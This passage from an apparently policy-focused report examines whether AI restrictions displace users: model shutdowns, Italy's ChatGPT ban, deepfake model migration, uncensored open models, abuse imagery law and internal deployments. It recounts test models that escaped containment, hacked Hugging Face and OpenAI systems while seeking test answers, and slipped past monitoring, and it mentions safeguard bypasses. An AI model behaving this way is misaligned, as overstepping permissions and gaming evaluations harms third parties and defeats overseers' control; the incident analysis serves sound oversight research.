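Chinese models were already ahead on OpenRouter before the order. Gordon reports that the four most-used models in the week of the shutdown all came from Chinese companies. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that, as of the week ending 22 November, Chinese models had led for 30 consecutive weeks, so the run began around the start of May. American companies using OpenRouter began sending more tokens to Chinese models than to American ones in March, according to Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*.

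Wallstreetcn puts the Chinese share among those American companies at about 58 per cent in July, three times its level in mid-January. The share peaked briefly at 63 per cent in the first week of the month, when Fable 5 was already back. The peak might be a small delayed effect of the shutdown or a normal fluctuation in a share that was growing fast anyway.

According to Taboga, the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62 per cent of OpenRouter traffic in January 2026 to 23 per cent in July, but their traffic nearly tripled, from 4.6 to 13.2 trillion tokens a week. Most of the growth in Chinese models therefore came from new use rather than from people abandoning American ones. Yicai reported 111 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19 trillion for American ones for a week in November. About 80 trillion of that week's total is unassigned, so Yicai's figures probably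 cover only the most popular models and should not be compared with Taboga's.

OpenRouter also covers only a small and unusual part of the market. Most of its users are developers who chose a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more readily than other customers. Yicai notes that the figures leave out companies' own APIs, cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that organisations run themselves. Anthropic sells mainly through its own apps and the big cloud platforms, so its own records would be much better evidence of what Fable 5's users did next. Many of them may have switched to Opus 4.8, as the error message suggested.

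Three days is also too short for people to come to depend on a model. Someone who started using Fable 5 on Tuesday and lost it on Friday could go back to whatever they had used before. A shutdown after six months might push far more people elsewhere, because by then companies would have built products around the model.

A better study would follow individual customers, as Danaher and colleagues did for piracy sites. It would compare heavy users of Fable 5 with similar customers who had not used it heavily, before the shutdown, during it and after 1 July. OpenRouter and Anthropic both have the records to do this. If the heavy users moved to GLM during the shutdown and came back in July, that would be good evidence that the order caused them to switch.

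### Who can see a user who leaves

Moving from Fable 5 to another model can change observability a lot or hardly at all, depending on how the user gets the new model. Anthropic required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards. A customer who switched to Opus 4.8 stayed with Anthropic, which could still filter requests and close accounts. One who switched to GPT-5.5 became OpenAI's customer, and American authorities could still ask OpenAI for the records.

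When a customer uses GLM-5.2 through a hosted service, the host still receives every request. If the host is Z.ai, the records belong to a company under Chinese law, and Taboga notes that Chinese security laws oblige companies to cooperate with state intelligence wherever their servers are. American investigators would find those records hard to get, as they did with the foreign websites that replaced Backpage. But anyone with enough processors can host an open-weight model, so the customer might instead use GLM-5.2 through an American cloud company that a US court can order to hand over records. That company could close the customer's account but could not stop them from using another host.

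The largest loss of control comes when a user downloads the weights and runs them privately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes this loss as permanent. All the GLM traffic in the June figures went through a host, so the rise from 1 to 7 per cent excludes anyone who moved to a private copy. Their number was probably small in the first weeks, because the hardware is expensive and even a well-funded company needs time to buy processors and set up a strong open model.

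The shutdown may affect private use more over several years. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told Gordon that companies and governments would look at non-American models, including "capable Chinese open-source models", until Washington explained how it decides which models to restrict. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without their own leading AI companies keep open-weight models as a backup and run models on computers they control. AISI also considers it an advantage that providers cannot change or retire open weights.

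These are legitimate users with good reasons to want a model that nobody can switch off. If many of them act on the advice, the order will have moved ordinary hospitals, banks and ministries to systems that providers cannot observe. Much of that use is harmless, so the main loss would be that providers have fewer records in which to notice a new kind of attack or failure.

### How close the substitutes were

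The effect of a cut-off also depends on how good the alternatives are. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short cybersecurity tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months before it. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

AISI also ran longer tests on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A model has to complete up to 32 steps of an attack across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI gives this result less weight because it comes from fewer tests. Its measurements for most of 2025 had put the lag at six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed.

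The open models were also cheaper. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The open models' safeguards were little obstacle. V4-Pro sometimes refused one of the short tasks but complied after a few more requests.

The four-to-seven-month figure understates how far the open models were behind Fable 5. It compares them with closed models from November 2025 to February 2026, and in April two newer closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat them. A joint test of the next strong Chinese model gives some idea of the remaining distance. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's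 Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed US models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that the model could turn into full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

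Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which reached only step 11 on average. Kimi K3's single complete attack shows that it can break into a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone gives it a foothold, though the simulation had no active defenders. The two institutes' overall score for Kimi K3 is uncertain because it rests on a single set of tasks.

The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off to measure their maximum capabilities, but customers get the models with safeguards on. Fable 5's filters deliberately blocked even some harmless security work, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Despite its lower scores, Kimi K3 might already have been more useful to an attacker who lacked the skill to get around Fable 5's filters. A user planning harm and a user with ordinary work can therefore have quite different substitutes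 for the same model.

The gap was small on general work. Taboga reports that Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines measures of reasoning, coding and knowledge. That was about the same as Opus 4.8 and behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot expected to publish the weights about six weeks after the Fable 5 shutdown, which would let anyone with enough hardware privately run a model about as good as the one Anthropic had offered as a fallback.

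In Commey's terms, the 18-day shutdown was much too short for adversaries to build or find a full replacement for Fable 5, so it withheld the model's best abilities from them. It also withheld those abilities from defenders, and Anthropic had already strongly filtered public access to them. The Amazon researchers' technique got Fable 5 to do only work that older models could also do, and Anthropic's tests suggest that the lag for this task was zero.

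### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns, and OpenAI restored the service at the end of the month. The block depended on the user's location, so a VPN could get around it, as with the American age-check laws. The Commerce Department's order instead depended on nationality, which an internet address does not reveal, and a VPN could not restore access to Fable 5 because Anthropic had switched it off everywhere.

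Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, measured how Italians reacted to the ChatGPT ban by comparing Italy with the other EU countries. They used daily data on Google searches and on Tor, a network that hides users' locations. On the first working day after the ban, search interest in VPNs was 52 points higher on Google's 100-point scale than their statistical model predicted. The effect faded over the next three days, as would be expected if people found a VPN and stopped searching. Use of Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder for websites to block, was about 9 per cent higher over the week, while ordinary Tor use barely changed.

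Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on VPN use, so the figures do not show how many people got through, as with the American searches. Many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work computers. Claude, Google's Bard and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot remained available, so some users could switch products instead.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also tested whether the ban affected work by following more than 36,000 programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after. Overall output did not change measurably. Less experienced programmers in Italy were about 10 per cent more likely to produce any output in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Experienced programmers resolved slightly fewer reported problems.

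People sometimes cite a much larger effect from an earlier version of the same study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which reported that the output of Italian developers fell by about half for two working days. That result came from some 8,000 professional users and measured output only by the publication of finished software versions, which happened on only about 2 per cent of user-days. Total activity did not fall. The 2024 paper replaced this version, so the 50 per cent figure should no longer be used.

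A separate study, *Beyond Code* (2025), found that Italian developers' productivity was 8.7 per cent lower in the first week of the ban. It used only that week because VPN use would otherwise have made the ban look less harmful than it was. Its data also show that searches for "VPN" rose during the ban and returned to normal afterwards, which suggests that Italians were looking for a way around it. The productivity findings are weak evidence about a cut-off today because programmers now rely on AI far more, and because ChatGPT in 2023 often gave beginners wrong code, which might explain why some did better without it.

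An Italian who used ChatGPT through a VPN was still using OpenAI's servers, so the company kept the conversation and could still apply its safeguards. The Italian authority lost more visibility, because it could no longer tell how many of the people it wanted to protect were still using the service.

### Accounts from countries that providers exclude

Some cut-offs are permanent. Gordon notes that OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China or Hong Kong. People there can still try to open an account that appears to be from somewhere else, or pay a middleman who holds such accounts to pass their requests along. The provider then sees the requests but not who is making them.

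In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold about 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Taboga, Anthropic attributed about 3.4 million of these to Moonshot. The claims are contested, and Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that it trained Kimi K3 on such data.

The 24,000 accounts are only the ones Anthropic found, so the real number may be higher. The figure also doesn't measure how many ordinary people in China use Claude through resellers, because the accusation concerns companies collecting training data for their own models. Calculating a displacement rate for the exclusion from this figure would require an estimate of Chinese demand.

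Because Claude runs on servers that Anthropic can monitor, the company could also see what the account holders asked for. Moonshot's queries focused on coding, software tool use and long multi-step tasks, the areas where Moonshot later reported Kimi K3's best results.

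## Private fine-tunes and models hosted abroad

Anthropic could count the fraudulent Claude accounts because their requests passed through its servers. Nobody keeps such a record for fine-tunes made from downloaded weights. Researchers count the ones on public model-sharing sites, which leaves out any that people keep to themselves or share privately.

### Models made to depict real people

Some image models are made to depict one particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that by December 2024, uploaders to Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, had labelled 34,439 of their models "Celebrity". Users had downloaded these models 14.9 million times. Almost 2,400 of them had appeared that month. One account had posted 975.

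About 80 per cent were LoRAs, small add-on files that change what a larger model draws. Some makers said they had used as few as 20 photographs, and according to one tutorial, making a LoRA could take 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found that most customers on Civitai's board for paid requests asked for a LoRA, which they can reuse and share, rather than a single picture.

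Hawkins and colleagues also went through 15,349 image models on Civitai and Hugging Face by hand. About 2,080 depicted identifiable people, 96 per cent of them women. Fewer than 200 of those models were on Hugging Face.

Labels are a poor guide to how people used the models. Civitai banned sexual images of real people, so uploaders had good reason to avoid the labels "nude" and "nsfw" (not safe for work), which appeared on fewer than 130 of the celebrity models.

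Counting celebrity models also misses most victims. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied a 4chan board where people ask strangers to make fake sexual images. Over 41 days in early 2026, it found 24,105 images and videos, about 56 per cent of which depicted people who were not celebrities. Software judged whether each person was a celebrity, and it was right for 88 of 100 test images. Current tools can animate a single photograph, so an abuser may not need a model of the victim.

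### After Civitai deleted them

In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Law was only part of the reason, but users lost access much as they would have under a rule on model releases.

Users began saving the models before the deletions started, and coordinated on the chat service Discord. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported in July that more than 5,000 had reappeared on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name would not find them. People who knew about a separate archive site could look up a deleted model there and follow a link to the copy.

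The reporter found the copies using a list of deleted models made by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, two University of Zurich researchers. The list gave each file's hash, a fingerprint computed from the contents that stays the same when someone renames the file. The researchers could make the list only because they had collected data from Civitai while the models were public.

Researchers found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people and that about 10 per cent of them had reappeared on Hugging Face within roughly two months. This is the closest available estimate of a displacement rate for a model-sharing site, but it counts files and doesn't measure use. The people archiving the models may have saved the most popular ones first, and they were still adding more. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) notes that people could also keep copies on their own machines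 or share them through private channels, and nobody has counted those copies.

Later figures for models that survived a deletion cannot be compared with this one. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight sites for image models whose makers advertised uses that the sites' own policies prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947 up to May 2026, counting each version and copy separately. The category is broad, with 38 per cent involving copyrighted characters or other intellectual property and only 935 models depicting real people. An archive site with no published content policy listed 8,318 of the models.

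| Source | Group of models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 404 Media | Models of real people that Civitai had deleted | About 10% reappeared on Hugging Face |
| Wang and colleagues | Harmful image models on the archive site | The original site had removed 12% |
| Cui and colleagues | Sexual models that 4chan users shared through one archive | The original site had deleted 63% at least once |

Only the 404 Media figure is based on the deleted models. The others are based on models that people could still find, so they leave out every model that disappeared for good.

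Wang and colleagues also describe a sudden migration to the archive site. About 79 per cent of the harmful models it added in April 2025 are dated 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. A jump on one day looks more like an automated bulk copy than many makers separately deciding to leave. New harmful models on Civitai itself barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May, so makers mostly carried on there.

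The archive also relies on a mainstream company, Hugging Face, as its main file host. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 files there to only 424 accounts. About 80 per cent of the folders had no description or an empty one, so moderators who rely on user reports could easily miss them. Wang and colleagues recommend that sites share the hashes of models they remove, which would catch exact copies but not slightly altered files.

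There are weaker signs of movement to less visible channels. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) describes a brief rise in the sharing of such tools on 4chan in July and August 2025, and suggests that the activity may have been displaced from Civitai. One 4chan commenter wrote that a respected maker shared files only over BitTorrent "because he is American". Though only a single remark, this is rare direct evidence of someone choosing a channel for legal reasons.

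*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studies images instead of models. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Within a week MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such images, closed after losing a service provider. On three other forums, posting of fake sexual images stayed at or above the level predicted from other sections of the same forums.

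That is good evidence that users of those forums were not deterred. But the comparison leaves out the posts that MrDeepfakes lost, so it does not show that the total number of posts stayed the same. Activity on one forum had also started rising before the House vote.

### Language models that no longer refuse

Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* studied 8,608 language models that people had altered to stop them refusing requests, and found that more than half came in a format meant for ordinary home computers. A newer count in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 altered originals and 8,164 repackaged copies published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, or about 2.4 copies for each original.

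At least 1,055 accounts made originals, but three accounts made 52 per cent of the copies. Acting against those three would therefore affect more files than pursuing the accounts that made the originals. It could also remove much harmless work, because one of the three belongs to a student who had repackaged more than 26,000 models, most of them ordinary.

Production rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338 after November 2025, when a free tool reduced the work to a single command. If a release rule had taken effect that month, a before-and-after comparison would have mixed the rule's effect with the tool's. 10a Labs used an AI system to classify the models and did not check its accuracy by hand. Its search did not cover private folders, Chinese sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope, or models that people run without sharing.

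Public code shows some of what people do with altered models. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that use or recommend them, and classed a quarter as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve lawful or harmful purposes. If a rule led developers to hide such projects, investigators would lose this source of warning even if the projects continued.

After members of Congress watched a demonstration of altered models in April 2026, Representative Andy Ogles said that some of this software was available on "kind of the black market". The public radio station WYSU (2026) pointed out that anyone can download the models and the tools for making them from Hugging Face and GitHub. A ban on publishing them might create the black market that Ogles described.

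### Abuse imagery, and laws on possession and purpose

It is usually hard to prove that a private fine-tune has hurt anyone. The clearest exception is sexual images of children. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) explains that people can fine-tune models on photographs of real abuse, which harms the same victims again. The report comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such images and works to remove them. Modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making AI images of this kind, according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

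IWF analysts assessed 8,029 realistic AI images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (YJLC, 2026), a legal summary, reports that 3,443 of them were videos, a 26,385 per cent increase, which implies 13 videos the year before. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

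These figures cover only what analysts found online. The charity had already warned in an October 2023 report that offenders could legally download the software and make images offline, with no chance of detection. Nobody knows how many people do this and never share the results.

Searching for the models themselves is also inconclusive. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that searching Civitai and Hugging Face for coded terms associated with abusive imagery returned more than 29,000 models. Some of the terms are ordinary words, so many of the results may be unrelated to abuse.

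If a law banned only the publication of such a fine-tune, its maker could comply by keeping it private. The offence British ministers announced in February 2025 also covers making or possessing an AI tool designed to produce child sexual abuse images, and carries up to five years in prison. Someone who trains such a model at home and shows it to nobody still breaks the law. The offence does not cover an ordinary image model merely because an offender could misuse it, so it gives most developers no reason to move or hide their work.

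A possession offence could also apply to people who test models for this ability. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting approved organisations, including the IWF, do this testing legally.

Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to the EU's AI Act has banned "nudification" apps, which make people in photographs appear undressed. The ban also covers AI-made child sexual abuse imagery. It depends on a system's purpose, so publishing a system under an open-source licence does not exempt it. But the Act generally does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional reasons, so a hobbyist's private fine-tune falls mainly under national criminal law.

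IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* calls on the EU to ban the creation, possession and distribution of models fine-tuned to generate child sexual abuse material. EU lawmakers could do this in the revision of the Child Sexual Abuse Directive that they are still debating.

Police will often find a private model only when they have another reason to search a computer, such as images that its owner shared. The threat of prison also gives offenders more reason to hide, which is consistent with Sanchirico's argument about detection avoidance. This added secrecy is easier to accept here than under a general release rule. A model made for child sexual abuse has no legitimate users, so banning it destroys no useful work.

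### Models on people's own servers

Most people who run AI models themselves do so for ordinary reasons. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studies r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit community for people who run models on their own machines. It sorts 52,518 posts by topic and closely reads 134 of the most discussed. Members wanted privacy, reliability, control over the model, a chance to experiment, and a way around filters they found too strict. They also complained that the software was hard to learn and that closed models were better at some tasks.

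The posts date from March 2023 to January 2025, before the EU's duties on general-purpose models and the American state laws took effect, so these motives existed without those rules. Lee and colleagues did not measure how common each motive was, and people who post in such a community are probably keener than most users. Many people would cite privacy with or without a new rule, so a survey taken after one would have to ask what they had used before and when they switched.

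Security researchers can see part of this private use from outside. Over 293 days, *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning firm Censys, found 175,000 publicly accessible computers in 130 countries running models with Ollama, a free program for self-hosting. About 23,000 of these machines produced most of the observations. Nearly half of all the machines let the model use other software, for example to run code.

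Scans for exposed Ollama servers miss everyone who keeps the program's default setting, which accepts connections only from the same computer. They also miss people who use other programs or protect their servers properly. A scan can list the models on an exposed machine, but it can't show who uses them or what for. Researchers could repeat the scans before and after a release rule to see whether self-hosting had jumped, but they would never find a small group of careful criminals this way.

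### Development and hosting abroad

Much of the AI activity outside the reach of Western release rules began there rather than moving there. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were Chinese companies before those rules existed, and much fine-tuning now starts from their open-weight models. By 10a Labs' count, Chinese models were the basis for 1 per cent of new altered models and copies in early 2024, 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, and between 43 and 51 per cent since then. Alibaba's Qwen models account for 80 per cent of the Chinese total. 10a Labs thinks most makers chose Qwen because it was widely available, not because they preferred Chinese models.

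An American restriction can therefore fail even if it displaces no developer. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI ran before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well as OpenAI's model on questions about troubleshooting biological work. Blocking the American model would have left close substitutes available, although OpenAI concluded that releasing it could add some new biological capabilities.

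American businesses also use Chinese models for commercial reasons. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report that named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the report attributes the trend to the models' low price, good performance and ease of customisation. None of these reasons comes from release rules, though the June shutdown of Fable 5 may have given some companies another reason to use Chinese models.

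The chairs consider the trend a security risk and warn that replacing the models later would take years. They recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. Restricting buyers under US law is more practical than trying to stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, but a ban covering only government contractors would not affect most private users.

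A foreign host can have strict rules without fully enforcing them. LiblibAI, a Chinese site for image models, prohibits or restricts 16 of the 17 kinds of harmful use that Wang and colleagues list, more than Civitai does. It still hosted 1,708 of the harmful models they found.

#### Limits that Beijing could set

The Chinese government could also reduce the supply by adding the weights of advanced models to its list of technologies that companies need permission to export. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms of the kind that TikTok uses, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's American business.

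Existing copies would keep working, so such a limit would mainly affect later models. If 10a Labs is right that fine-tuners use whatever is widely available, many would switch to the best open models from other countries. The limit could slow misuse in a way that no American release rule can, but foreign researchers would be unable to examine new Chinese models in full.

#### Training in other countries

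The clearest case of a rule pushing AI work abroad involves chip exports. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in data centres in Southeast Asia, a practice that had grown after Washington tightened its limits on Nvidia chip sales to China that April. The companies rented the computing power from foreign owners, which US export rules generally allowed. DeepSeek was reportedly an exception, training in China on chips it had stockpiled.

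This displacement may have made the work easier for American officials to influence. A data-centre owner in Malaysia or Singapore knows who its customers are and needs American chips to expand. American officials can attach conditions to further sales, which they cannot do for a data centre in China that runs on Chinese chips. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned cloud providers that they might need a licence if they knew that a Chinese customer's training would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training.

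Chip controls matter much less for private fine-tuning. About 41 per cent of the altered language models and copies in 10a Labs' data have between three and eight billion weights, which is small enough to run on many laptops. Making a celebrity LoRA takes only a good gaming graphics card.

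## Evidence on AI models kept inside companies

Private fine-tunes mostly start from models that anyone can download, so researchers have a rough idea of what they can do. A company's internal model may be more capable than anything publicly available. Under a rule that applies at release, officials may learn nothing about such a model until the company sells or publishes it, and some internal models are never released.

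Developers usually use a new model internally before customers can. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its staff widely used Mythos Preview "during the later stages of its development". OpenAI has said its researchers used its coding tool, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex. Models that do this kind of work affect the public even if no outsider ever uses them, because they help build the models the company later sells.

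Models also tend to have fewer safeguards and wider permissions inside a company. Kwon and Casper report that developers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because a model that refuses is less useful for research. An internal model may also be able to read the company's private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Companies accept the added risk because the users are employees. But an employee could still cause harm with such a system, either on purpose or through a badly worded instruction.

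### Three gaps in the law

Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, and the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, which companies can sign to show they comply. They found that all four leave gaps in coverage, the timing of checks, and what officials can find out.

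| Law or bill | Does it cover internal use? | When must the company reassess a model? | What do officials receive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably, once the model is part of a system in use in the EU | When the company judges that its abilities have changed materially | A general description of safety procedures, and reports of serious incidents |
| SB 53 (California) | Yes, though some duties depend on using a model "extensively" | Quarterly risk summaries; yearly review of the safety framework | Confidential summaries and incident reports |
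| RAISE Act (New York) | The same, if there is a link to New York | The same | The same, plus a register of developers |
| Federal bill | In principle, but with no penalty before release | Before release | Code, training data and weights, on request |

The coverage gap comes from unclear wording. The EU AI Act mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market. One of its recitals (explanatory notes at the start of the Act) treats a model as being on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. This probably brings most internal models under the Act, though this is untested. The Act also exempts systems built purely for scientific research, an exemption that Kwon and Casper think should not cover using AI to speed up commercial development. California and New York do not define "extensively", which could refer to how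 long staff use a model, how many use it, or how much the company relies on the results.

Disclosures about internal models are hard to time because these models need not come in fixed versions. Customers want a product to stay stable, but a company can fine-tune an internal model every day, connect it to new tools and split it into variants. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and adjusts throughout February. By March it may have quite different abilities, even though no single adjustment was large enough to require a new disclosure under the company's own criteria. The next quarterly summary would eventually cover the changes.

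Even where the laws clearly cover internal models, officials get limited information about them. SB 53 requires companies to submit summaries of the risk from internal use but not the underlying test results, and it gives officials no way to verify the summaries. The EU requires a detailed report on a model's abilities only when the company places the model on the market. The federal bill would let officials demand a company's model weights, but they would first need to know that the company had a model worth asking about. SB 53 partly makes up for the lack of information by protecting employees who report dangers, but only those whose jobs involve critical safety risks. New York's act has no such protection.

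The law has changed only a little since January. The federal bill has not become law, and New York's act is not yet in force. Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, which strengthens enforcement of the existing duties but does not extend them. The American government's August framework affects internal use only during the review before a release. The audits promised in the White House accord would provide more of the missing information, but they are voluntary.

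### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure how well they could exploit software flaws, and had meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were searching for the answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI had never planned to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on general sale that month, played a smaller part.

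| Date (2026) | What people knew |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks, using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, but staff let the test continue |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate |
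| 20 July | OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible |
| 28 July | OpenAI said that the main model was an internal prototype |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its full technical report |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, through its own monitoring, and reported it to the police. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it did not know which model the attacker had used, and suggested either a hosted model with bypassed safeguards or an open-weight model without restrictions. Neither was correct, and investigators outside OpenAI could hardly have identified a model that OpenAI had not announced.

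Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the signals from May and June, some of which OpenAI admits could have triggered an earlier response. Almost eight weeks passed between the first unauthorised internet access, on 26 May, and the alert that led OpenAI to the intrusion. All these signals were inside the company, so no outsider could have noticed them and asked questions.

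OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives unusually direct evidence that safeguards differ inside and outside a company. OpenAI was already using software to check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble in most internal coding work, but not in this test. The company calculates that the current version of the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This probably overstates how well the software would have worked in July, because OpenAI improved it with this incident in mind. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT cut the tendency to attack infrastructure during the test more than 100-fold.

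After hosted models refused to help analyse the attack, Hugging Face's staff used the open-weight GLM-5.2 and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Running it on their own machines also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company. Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack, but did not conclude that providers should drop their safeguards. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to a programme for vetted defenders. Such a programme would help organisations that enrol early, but not one that first discovers the filters during an attack.

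No release rule would have required a check on the research model, because OpenAI was not going to release it. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the problem. Apollo tests models inside AI companies and would benefit from more of this work, but OpenAI's dates support the argument, since the unauthorised behaviour began during training.

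SB 53's duty to report incidents may not have applied either. Reportable incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that harms only computer systems might not meet either description.

Outsiders learned of the research model in stages. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's first statement gave only a basic overview and did not name the model. OpenAI later commissioned an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation. They published their own findings on the same day as OpenAI's report. In the weeks after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests. One visible incident therefore brought others to light, the kind of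 benefit that warning value measures.

All this depended on a victim noticing and speaking up. The same agents also got deep into OpenAI's internal systems, and the public knows this only because OpenAI included it in its report. If the agents had stopped there, OpenAI would have had much less reason to publish anything. It is unknown how many similar incidents have stayed private.

### Whether release rules keep models inside

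The break-in shows how little outsiders can see, but it does not show that regulation caused the secrecy. Internal use counts as displacement only if the company would have released the model without the rule. OpenAI says it built the July research model for internal use from the start.

Companies had reasons other than regulation to keep models internal before most release rules existed. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. The interviewers asked whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer, 10 expected companies to keep such models internal, 4 expected public release, and 6 thought it would depend,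 for example on the company.

The interviews also brought out reasons on each side:

| Reason | Pushes toward | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over competitors | Internal use | 12 |
| Limited computing power | Internal use | 10 |
| Security and fear of copying | Internal use | 6 |
| Need for revenue and investors | Release | 10 |
| Government intervention | Release | 7 |

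Computing power matters because a company cannot use the same processors to serve customers and do its own research at the same time. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries, in which case selling access would be a poor use of the processors. The fear of copying is mainly about distillation. A participant expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and sell only smaller models distilled from it. The public would then see only models weaker than the best one, even if no rule restricted releases.

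Participants mostly mentioned governments as a force for openness. They thought officials might use transparency rules or, in one prediction, an FBI raid to stop companies from hoarding such powerful systems. Regulation was not among the common reasons given for keeping models internal. But the interviews took place before California's and New York's laws and the American government's interventions of 2026, so participants may not have considered them.

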